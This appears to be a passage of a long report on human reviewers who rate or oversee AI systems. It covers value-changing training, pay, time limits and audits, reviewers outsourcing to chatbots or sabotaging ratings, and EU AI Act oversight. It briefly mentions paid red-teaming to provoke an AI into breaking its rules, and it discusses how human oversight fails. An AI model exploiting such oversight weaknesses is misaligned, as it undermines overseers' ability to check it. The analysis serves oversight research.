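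The judges serve for life, and nobody from the course could check or punish them. This makes it unlikely that they were merely complying, and suggests that many came to believe some of what they had learned. But they may have had other reasons to change. Ash and colleagues found that Republican-appointed judges who took the course were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. District judges who took it also seem to have been more likely to be promoted, at least under Republican presidents.

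In an earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that after the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* gave judges more freedom over sentences, trained judges imposed sentences 20%, or ten months, longer. The main text of the 2024 manuscript doesn't repeat this result, so it deserves less weight. If it is right, strict rules can hide a difference in values until someone relaxes the rules. A developer might likewise not discover what its reviewers think until it shortens the guidelines.

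The federal judges have secure jobs and write out their reasons, and they spent two weeks on the subject. They resemble experienced overseers more than online platform reviewers who compare chatbot answers for a few months.

### Training against implicit bias

Researchers measure implicit bias indirectly. In a typical test, people press keys to sort words and faces into categories. If they are slower when "good" shares a key with Black faces than when it shares one with white faces, researchers count the difference as a bias, whatever opinions those people express.

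*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies tested many procedures, from pairing a group with pleasant words to asking people to try to be unbiased. The meta-analysis used a statistical method that can rank procedures even if no single study compared them directly. Procedures that gave people a goal of being less biased reduced scores on implicit measures by 0.29 standard deviations, and those that directly weakened the link between two ideas, such as a group and a stereotype, reduced them by 0.23.

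Behaviour changed much less. Directly weakening the link changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, which Forscher and colleagues call trivial. The only other significant effect on behaviour came from six procedures that made people feel threatened, and threat had no clear effect on the implicit measures. The researchers found no sign that changes in the implicit measures led to changes in behaviour, though they warn that poor measurement could have hidden a connection.

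This is good evidence that a test score can improve while behaviour stays much the same. An employer who gives reviewers an hour of bias training and tests them at the end may learn only that the training changed their scores. The evidence about longer training is weak, because only 3% of the samples had more than one training session and fewer than 7% took a test after the first session ended. Forscher said in the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior* that people tend to assume the effects of such training last, although hardly any of the studies had checked.

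These experiments also differ greatly from AI reviewing. About 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, and most participants weren't doing a job. The tests also record quick reactions, whereas reviewers compare answers deliberately.

### Students who studied the ethics of eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) came closer to showing what people do when nobody seems to be checking. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university to discuss either factory-farmed meat or charitable giving. The meat group read a ten-page article arguing for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an optional video. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, who didn't know anyone would examine their purchases.

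Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on purchases, partly because philosophy professors condemn meat much more often than other professors but report eating about as much of it. His co-authors had predicted the drop. One was Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism who had argued for moral expertise in 1972.

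A second measure showed no effect. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for another campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of the students who used them bought a meal without meat. Few students used the vouchers, so the test could have missed a small effect.

The teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, so students may have been responding to them rather than to the argument. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used assistants with varied diets and showed film of factory farms to only half of the groups. Meat purchases of at least $4.99 fell from 51% to 42% among 113 students with receipts, and didn't change among 226 students outside the courses. The film didn't change students' opinions, though it may have made the drop in purchases larger.

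It is less clear how long such changes last. The first experiment found no decline in the effect over the following weeks, but the researchers acknowledge, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *How Do Moral Philosophy Courses Affect Student Behavior?*, that they had little ability to detect one. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante that followed 215 economics students for an academic year. After a talk of about 55 minutes on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

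A newer experiment with 102 British students found a larger effect, but one that is easier to explain as compliance. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports that about 20% of those who watched a video about the environmental or ethical harms of meat chose a plant-based meal for a formal dinner, compared with none of those who watched an unrelated video. Neither video about meat had a significant effect by itself. The free dinner was the students' reward for watching, so some may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted.

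Unlike AI reviewers, students choosing lunch aren't applying someone else's standard, and no employer pays them to agree. The studies are more useful for what they measured. They used receipts that students didn't know anyone would read, and the equivalent for a reviewer is unaudited ratings.

### Why the results differ

Length of training could explain the difference, since the judges trained for two weeks and most participants in the bias studies had a single session. But a 50-minute discussion changed what students bought, so a short session can be enough for some purposes. Length may matter more for how long a change lasts and how widely people apply it. The economics students, who heard one talk, went back to their old habits within a year.

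The judges had chosen to attend, and might have resisted a course they were forced to take. The results also don't show how the course would have affected judges who stayed away. The philosophy students had chosen their course but not the discussion of meat, so people can be influenced by teaching on a topic they didn't choose. Reviewers are in a similar position, because they choose the job but not the guidelines that come with it.

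For an employer, the most useful distinction is probably between giving reasons and giving commands. The economists and philosophy teachers gave reasons, which people could apply to a new case or at a different restaurant. Many of the bias procedures tried to change quick associations without giving people reasons to think differently. Reviewer training usually consists of rules and reference scores. It may teach a reviewer to mark down a response that says "as a chef, I like to..." without explaining what is wrong with it. If the trainer explains that lonely users may come to rely on a friend who doesn't exist, the reviewer has a reason she could believe and apply to other responses.

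Arguments don't always work, though. Students in the charity group, who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries, were less inclined to avoid luxuries than students who had read about meat. The researchers suggest that the argument may have backfired, or that it made students realise how much they would have to give up. They had chosen meat partly because students' opinions about it are unstable and avoiding it is simple. A reviewer with no firm opinion on chatbots posing as human may likewise accept a new argument about that much more readily than one about abortion.

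The studies also measured different things, and nobody has compared arguments with commands while keeping the length of training and the audience the same. An AI developer could do that fairly cheaply by training half of its new reviewers with rules and reference scores and the other half with the same material plus reasons, then comparing the two groups' unaudited ratings and their opinions after they leave the job.

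### What data workers say about clients

Interviews with data labelers suggest that many apply a client's standard without being asked to believe in it. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher in the hierarchy, especially clients, strongly influenced the labels. The staff largely took this for granted and treated the choice of categories as a technical matter.

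*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) used 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents to study three online platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. It concluded that instructions make the data reflect the client's view of the world, and that workers who badly need the money learn to obey those instructions.

This work is closer to AI reviewing than courtrooms or cafeterias are, though much of it involved labelling raw data rather than judging AI answers. It also adds a possibility missing from the table. A worker who sorts faces into the client's categories all day may neither believe in the categories nor object to them, because the question never comes up. If someone asked for her private opinion, she might form it on the spot. But the xAI worker who spoke of a "MAGA version of ChatGPT" plainly noticed a difference between the company's standard and other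 people's.

### The case for reviewers who comply

Many people would be content with compliance alone. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the sociologist Max Weber wrote that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out an order as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, even when he thinks it wrong and his superiors have rejected his objections. Politicians are responsible for the policy. If officials followed their own consciences, a citizen's treatment would depend on which official she got, and voters couldn't change it.

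The same reasoning applies to a reviewer. Nobody elected her, few users know she exists, and her opinions may be worse than the company's. If she follows a written standard, outsiders can read it, object to it and press for a change, which they can't do with the private convictions of thousands of contractors. Following the standard also requires less of her than agreeing with it, since she can apply the rule against flattery at work and still enjoy a flattering chatbot at home.

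The argument fails when the guidelines are secret, as those for Project Lily and xAI were until they leaked. A reviewer who follows secret rules doesn't make anyone more accountable. Even when outsiders can read the rules, they need some way to change them, and users don't elect a company's management the way citizens elect politicians.

### The case for reviewers who dissent

People often want a human reviewer because a person may notice that something is wrong. A reviewer who gives whatever verdict she thinks the company wants adds no judgment beyond the guidelines, and asking more reviewers like her doesn't add any either. A language model that has read the guidelines might do the same work for less money.

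Dennis Thompson criticised Weber's kind of neutrality in *The Possibility of Administrative Ethics* (1985). He argued that officials use discretion all the time, so they can't leave every moral judgment to their superiors. He also thought the neutral view wrongly reduces their choices to obeying or resigning, when they could object within the organisation, ask for other work or protest openly.

A right to dissent is risky if reviewers exercise it by quietly rating according to their own views. Some reviewers will be prejudiced or mistaken, and nobody reading the ratings can tell whether they follow the official standard or the reviewer's own. Thompson's alternatives mostly avoid this problem because other people know that the official disagrees.

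### A reviewer told to prefer a harmful answer

Suppose a company tells reviewers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's training data. A user asks for a week of 700-calorie daily menus before a wedding. Answer A provides the menus. Answer B explains why eating so little is risky and offers more moderate menus. A ranks higher under the guidelines, but the reviewer used to work on an eating disorders ward and thinks A could seriously harm some of the people who ask.

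Someone who favours compliance would tell her to rank A first. Her time on the ward may have led her to mistake ordinary vanity for illness, and the company may deal with dangerous requests at another stage. OpenAI also chose that order partly to avoid needless refusals. But if she ranks A first and says nothing, the company loses what may be the most relevant experience on the project.

Ranking B first without explanation is no better. Suppose a hundred reviewers judge this pair, and each ranks A first, as intended, 95% of the time. By the formula given earlier, A's score ends up 2.94 above B's. If 20 of the reviewers secretly reverse their verdicts, A's share of the verdicts drops to 77% and the score gap to 1.21. The model still learns to prefer A, and the company sees lower agreement among reviewers, which it may blame on carelessness and try to correct by training them more.

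It would be better to let her give two verdicts, one following the guidelines and one her own, with a short reason for any difference. The guideline verdict keeps the ratings consistent, and her own gives the company twenty explained objections instead of an unexplained drop in agreement. Part of her objection is factual, so the company could ask a doctor how dangerous the menus are. If the doctor agrees with her, the guidelines contained the skill error.

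Giving two verdicts takes longer than giving one, and it is useless unless someone has to read and answer the objections. A reviewer must also decide what to do if the company reads her objection and keeps the rule. If the risk is moderate, she can reasonably keep applying it, as Weber would have advised. If she believes the answer is likely to kill someone, she should refuse to rate it, because others can see that a rating is missing.

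Training that changes reviewers' values would make objections like hers rarer. That is welcome if the training corrected a mistake, but the judges' course shows that whoever pays for persuasive teaching can also change how people use their discretion. A company could check whether values have changed by collecting reviewers' own verdicts alongside their verdicts under the guidelines, before training and again some months later. If reviewers' own verdicts have moved toward the guidelines, the company should find out which reasons persuaded them before treating their agreement as evidence that the guidelines are right.

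## How pay, time limits and audits change the judgments reviewers give

A reviewer can know the guidelines well and agree with them, yet still submit a verdict that doesn't follow them. She may not have time to check the answer, or may know too little about its subject. She may expect an auditor to disagree with her, or let a chatbot decide. Her ratings then no longer reflect what she learned in training, and the developer usually can't tell why.

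Much of the evidence on American reviewers comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The union represents some of these workers and is trying to organise more. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. Some respondents wrote or collected material instead of rating it, and nobody measured the quality of the respondents' work. The survey is useful for learning how companies organise the work, but it can't show how common each problem is or how much it harms the ratings.

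### Too little time to check

Contracting firms often set an "average estimated time" for each task. 69% of survey respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of those felt that the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the contracting firm Telus described getting five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was still paid for five, so working more carefully could halve a reviewer's hourly pay. At the $14 an hour that a Telus worker in Virginia reported earning, it would fall to $7, slightly less than the federal minimum wage.

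A former Outlier worker described having about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Some projects also had a time limit, such as an hour, after which the task expired and the worker earned nothing. A reviewer who hasn't verified a claim after 55 minutes has to guess or lose the pay for that hour.

People who had trained AI systems made similar complaints in interviews with The Guardian, which SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises. They described unreasonably short deadlines, unclear instructions and medical answers they weren't qualified to assess. The SlashGear writer, who had done such work for other companies, had also found the deadlines too short. Workers had already told Bloomberg in 2023 that they reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot at great speed for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors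 say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

People make more mistakes when they are rushed. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2022) is a reading test with passages of several thousand words. People who had less than a minute to search a passage answered only about half the questions correctly, while people without a time limit got over 90% right. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for skimmers, so the gap would be smaller for many ordinary ratings. But a reviewer who skims is also likely to miss an invented reference or a wrong sum.

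A time limit can also change which values a rating expresses. Suppose the guidelines put accuracy first. A reviewer with ten minutes can check the facts and rank the more accurate answer higher, but if she has only two, she can judge only length, layout and tone. She will then reward a neat answer even though she still cares more about accuracy. Other reviewers under the same limit rely on the same features, so their errors accumulate instead of cancelling out, which adds to the bias toward long, polished answers that Lambert warns about.

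Reviewers can sometimes skip or escalate a task instead of guessing. More than 60% of those surveyed did this at least occasionally because the time limit was too short, and 33% did it every week. The hard tasks then go to whoever is still willing to take them. Skipping can also cost reviewers money, because only 30% of respondents earned anything while they waited for new tasks.

On one Outlier project, pay depended directly on the verdict. Workers had two hours to provoke an AI into breaking its rules, and earned nothing if they failed. A worker with a borderline answer after 110 minutes has a strong reason to call it a violation, so the company might overestimate how often the model misbehaves.

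### Rating answers outside one's field

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks they haven't been adequately trained for. That figure seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never". More cautiously, 46% had this problem several times a week or more, and another 37% had it at least once a month. One worker at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, had to reach 97% accuracy after hardly any training, with documents that didn't cover the range of answers the worker had to rate.

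Even well-trained reviewers may have to judge subjects they don't know. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a change at GlobalLogic, based on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Raters had previously skipped requests for which they lacked "critical expertise", such as in coding or mathematics. The new rule required them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful, according to Engadget.

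Google replied that its raters do many kinds of tasks and provide valuable feedback. This is a reasonable defence of some ratings, since a rater who knows nothing about liver disease can still judge whether an answer about it is clear. But if she gives only one overall score and nobody reads her note, her praise for clear writing also counts as approval of the medical advice. Separate scores for clarity and accuracy, with an option to leave accuracy blank, would largely solve this.

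A reviewer may also be confident and wrong. A worker at a GlobalLogic subcontractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about an AI answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The worker called the claim "completely false". However, the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline, from limited evidence, that a ginkgo extract probably helps. The answer may well have stated too confidently that ginkgo could control the condition, but a rating that treats the idea as baseless trains the model to make a different mistake. A neurologist would have been more likely to catch both errors.

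### Predicting the auditor

Audits give reviewers a reason to care what someone else will think of their verdicts. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those earned nothing during the suspension. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a chatbot's reply to a grieving user is acceptable but is 80% sure the auditor will reject it. By her estimate, her verdict has an 80% chance of differing from the auditor's if she passes the reply and a 20% chance if she rejects it, whatever she thinks of the reply herself.

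Now suppose the company audits 20 of her ratings and cuts off her access to work if fewer than 15 match the auditor's. Her rating has a 95% chance of matching on each of 14 routine items and a 20% chance on each of the other six.

| What she does on the six contested items | Expected matches out of 20 | Chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| Reports her own view | 14.5 | 50% |
| Predicts the auditor's verdict | 18.1 | Under 1% |

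A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager stepped in, and thought an automated system had flagged them. Someone with the survey's median earnings ($15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week) would lose about $5,650 in three months without work, and few people would risk that to record a preference about a chatbot's tone.

More generally, let q be the probability that the auditor disagrees with the reviewer's own view, and c what a mismatch costs her. Reporting her view has an expected cost of q × c, and reporting the opposite costs (1 − q) × c, so honesty costs her an extra

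(2q − 1) × c

If q is 0.5, she can't predict the auditor and might as well be honest. The pressure is greatest when she knows the auditor's views well and disagrees with them. If the company doesn't mark the audited items, she also has a reason to predict the auditor on every item. Asking her for two verdicts, as suggested earlier, would help only if the company promised not to penalize her for her own.

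Economists have studied the same problem in other workplaces. Canice Prendergast argued in *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) that workers will adjust their reports toward what they think their manager believes if the firm judges them by comparing those reports with the manager's opinion.

The company may want reviewers to predict the auditor's judgment. If the auditor understands the guidelines and applies them well, a reviewer who predicts the auditor also applies them well. This fails when the auditor knows less than the reviewer. Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, complained that a non-expert had marked down their response. Instead of handling the appeal properly, managers often said it was "a numbers game" and recommended doing more good work to raise the average. An expert who learns from this will give the rating they think a layperson would give. The audit figures will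 then improve, but the ratings won't reflect the expertise the company is paying for.

Unclear standards probably also push scores toward the middle. Suppose an audit accepts any score within one point of the auditor's on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 passes if the auditor gave a 3, 4 or 5, while a 7 passes only if the auditor gave a 6 or 7. A reviewer who can't predict the auditor's score may therefore give a 4 to an answer she thinks is excellent.

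Objecting openly can also seem risky. WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 GlobalLogic contractors on Google's AI projects had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. At least two filed complaints alleging that the company dismissed them for organising and speaking up, according to Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employ these workers and are responsible for their conditions. GlobalLogic gave no detailed response, and had earlier declined to comment to The Nation (2025). Colleagues who watched this may have become less willing to contest an audit, although the dispute wasn't about individual ratings.

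### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A reviewer who is bored or short of time or knowledge can hand the work to an AI model. An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33 to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers hired to summarise research abstracts used a language model. The estimate was based on the workers' keystrokes and on software that classified the summaries as human or synthetic.

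A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Workers in both studies wrote summaries, which chatbots do well. A reviewer who only has to click on the better answer saves less effort by asking a chatbot, so these percentages don't transfer directly to preference ratings.

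More recent evidence about reviewers themselves is anecdotal. In September 2026, Cox described internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had been let go for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Some of these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, but nobody has published a count of how many use AI. One contractor admitted using it, saying they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job, and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work.

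Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company, which removes anyone it catches using language models, told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement", bans the models in its contracts and invests heavily in detecting misuse. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's article, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

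According to one of the documents, auditors should not use AI detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, frequent dashes and other AI-style punctuation, and very fast work, and they judge the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors also post examples on the messaging service Slack and ask whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

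An auditor's judgment that a contractor used AI is only an opinion, and the auditor may never find out whether it was right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and auditors correctly suspect 70% of them but also suspect 5% of the honest ones. They would accuse 140 contractors who used AI and 40 who didn't, so 22% of the accused would be innocent. An honest contractor who writes fast and often uses dashes would have trouble defending herself if nobody told her what the evidence was.

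Some reviewers have used AI because their managers told them to. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, was helping to improve Google's models. He said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on research. Gemini is likely to repeat many of its own mistakes when a rater asks it to check them, so this is a poor way to find its errors.

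The harm from a reviewer's use of an AI model depends on what she asks it. If she uses it to look up a drug dose and then confirms the dose elsewhere, it may prevent a skill error. The 2023 follow-up found that AI-written summaries were good but very similar to one another. When researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer essential keywords, so a ban can lower quality somewhat.

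If a reviewer asks a chatbot which answer is better, her rating reflects the preferences the chatbot acquired from its developer, its earlier reviewers and the text it learned from, rather than her own values or training. A company could recruit people in five countries, train them for a week and still receive the same chatbot's preferences from many of them. Asking reviewers to explain their ratings doesn't solve this, because the chatbot can write the explanations too.

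A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of the team, drawn equally from both sides, then start leaving the choice to the same chatbot.

| Who chooses | Share of ratings for A | Gap between the reward model's scores | Chance that two reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 60% | +0.41 | 52% |
| 30% use a chatbot that prefers A | 72% | +0.94 | 60% |
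| 30% use a chatbot that prefers B | 42% | −0.32 | 51% |

If the chatbot picks B, it reverses the result against the wishes of most of the team, and agreement hardly changes. If it picks A, agreement rises by eight points, and the company could easily conclude that its training had worked.

### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

The contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they rated at random or picked the worst answer, sometimes to sabotage the training. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. They doubted that their bad ratings made much difference, because hundreds of others rate the same results, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", according to the fuller quotation in International Business Times Australia.

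The doubt is probably justified for one person on a large project. Consistent sabotage should also be easy to detect. On 20 comparisons where one answer is clearly better, someone who guesses will match the reference answer about ten times, and someone who always picks the worse answer will almost never match it. A contractor who avoided removal either sabotaged only some of the ratings or worked on projects with few such checks. Training in the guidelines would not have fixed this, because the contractor objected to the purpose of the work, not to any particular standard.

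### Whether more pay or time helps

More time should help whenever a reviewer has something to look up, as the reading test suggests. It is less likely to settle differences of taste, and the GDPval graders still often disagreed after spending an hour on each comparison.

Higher pay alone may not improve reviewers' work much. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but weren't more accurate. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily reportedly earn over $50 an hour, but one told Cox the work was "very rote", according to Tom's Hardware. Bored reviewers may be tempted to use a chatbot even on well-paid projects.

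But those workers in 2009 earned more for each task, however long they spent on it. A Telus reviewer who stops earning after five minutes does any further checking unpaid. Paying her for the time she needs would fix this, and it wouldn't have to raise her hourly rate.

Google's search raters had their pay raised in 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to $14, which created a chance to compare their ratings before and after. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call the raise a victory for the workers but don't report whether the ratings improved. Workers told WIRED that GlobalLogic paid its own staff about $28 to $32 an hour while outside agencies paid $18 to $22, according to Particle News, so GlobalLogic could compare the two groups' judgments. But the groups may also differ in experience, so it would be better to assign reviewers at random to different time limits and compare their accuracy on answers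 with known errors.

Bonuses for quality have worked better than higher pay rates when quality was easy to measure. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that such bonuses could improve proofreading, where the researchers knew how many errors the text contained. The same scheme would suit a reviewer who checks invoices. But a bonus for matching an auditor's taste in eulogies would raise c in the formula above and give the reviewer another reason to hide her own taste.

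## Reviewers with authority to override an AI decision

Reviewers who can override an AI decide individual cases, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, so European law places requirements on their employers and on the companies that supply the AI.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that sort job applicants, score people's credit or decide on public benefits as high-risk, along with many that form part of medical devices. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, this means enabling overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

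- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems automatically ("automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that choice. The Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not remove it. Suppliers also can't control some of its causes, such as time pressure, because the employer decides how long overseers have for each case.

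The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It doesn't define how much training is necessary.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

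Until then, the Act's main training requirement for these overseers is the general duty of AI literacy in Article 4, which the Omnibus weakened. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. An employer who offers a course has probably done much of what Article 4 requires, even if some staff learn little from it. Article 26 will be stricter, because it concerns the competence of the overseers themselves.

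The Act also leaves open whose values an overseer should apply. The purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overseer who rejects applicants because they are women is plainly working against it. But the article doesn't specify how much accuracy a bank should give up for equal treatment, or what an overseer should do if her idea of fairness differs from her employer's.

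### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a large experiment on whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. To simulate a job, each person added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. To simulate a loan, they imagined receiving 100 points, which would grow to 300, and decided how many to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The fair models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality.

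Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of AI it came from, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

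The reviewers mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever AI they had. Following the AI in a tenth of cases and choosing at random in the rest would give the same result.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research service, correctly stresses that overseers were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was fair. This could give the impression that they accepted all of its output, but these professionals relied on it too little to make money. The AI Act is concerned with the opposite problem, people relying on AI too much.

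| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the workers they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, since the models learned from the same 528 people they later graded.

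The AI's influence was weak but still affected who was chosen. The discriminatory AI favoured men and Germans, and professionals who used it chose Italian applicants less often. The accounts of its effect on women conflict. Without the AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that the discriminatory AI turned this preference into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the full report finds only that men's disadvantage shrank, though it reversed among male professionals.

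The professionals' own biases mattered too. Before seeing any applicants, both Germans and Italians tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Without AI, the Germans acted on this preference, but the Italians showed no clear favouritism. The fair AI took no account of nationality, but it didn't remove the German professionals' bias against Italians. An organisation could therefore buy a fair system, appoint a conscientious overseer and still treat Italians worse because its office is in Germany.

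The researchers also tested whether accurate information from an unbiased AI could make a manager's prejudice affect hiring more, a concern they credit to the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would do a job at a quality of 7 and a man at 6, and a prejudiced manager hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. If the manager has to guess, he may overestimate the woman at 8 and underestimate the man at 5, and hire her. If the AI gives him the true figures, he hires the man. The experiment found no consistent sign of this effect, since stated preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it.

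The professionals' own reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. Those who used the discriminatory AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair one, despite the warning. How much people said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. An employer will probably learn very little by asking overseers whether they rely too much on the system.

### What the professionals said afterwards

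The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, and seven of them, all working in Italy, joined group discussions. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One banker asked whether they were supposed to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said that whether a characteristic should count depended on company policy. Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

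The law gives the overseer power to reverse the AI's decision, but if she sees herself as the bank's representative, she will use that power for the bank, and her reviews will express its values. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is. The experiment may also have encouraged it, because the professionals' pay rewarded performance and not fairness.

Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Lenders may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

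They also believed that they could see how an applicant's characteristics fitted together, while the AI only added up points. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that the opposite may be true. The models could account for combinations of characteristics, but the software that explained their advice reduced it to a plus or minus for each one. The explanation was easy to read but misled people about how the system worked. This is a problem for a law that relies on overseers interpreting the system's output correctly.

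### Green's argument against relying on overseers

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green had already argued that overseers can't do what the law expects of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
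2. This protects the public only if overseers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and override mainly the bad ones.
3. Research shows that people usually can't do this reliably.
4. Requirements meant to make oversight more meaningful, such as explanations of the algorithm's output, haven't been shown to solve the problem.

These policies provide a false sense of security, make it easier to justify faulty algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff.

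The first premise fairly describes the AI Act's approach, although the Act also requires testing, good data and other safeguards. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, makes a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He thinks too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is involved.

The second premise is more demanding than it looks. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the overseer overrides, and f the share of right ones that she overrides. If each decision is a yes or no, her overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if

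e × h > (1 − e) × f

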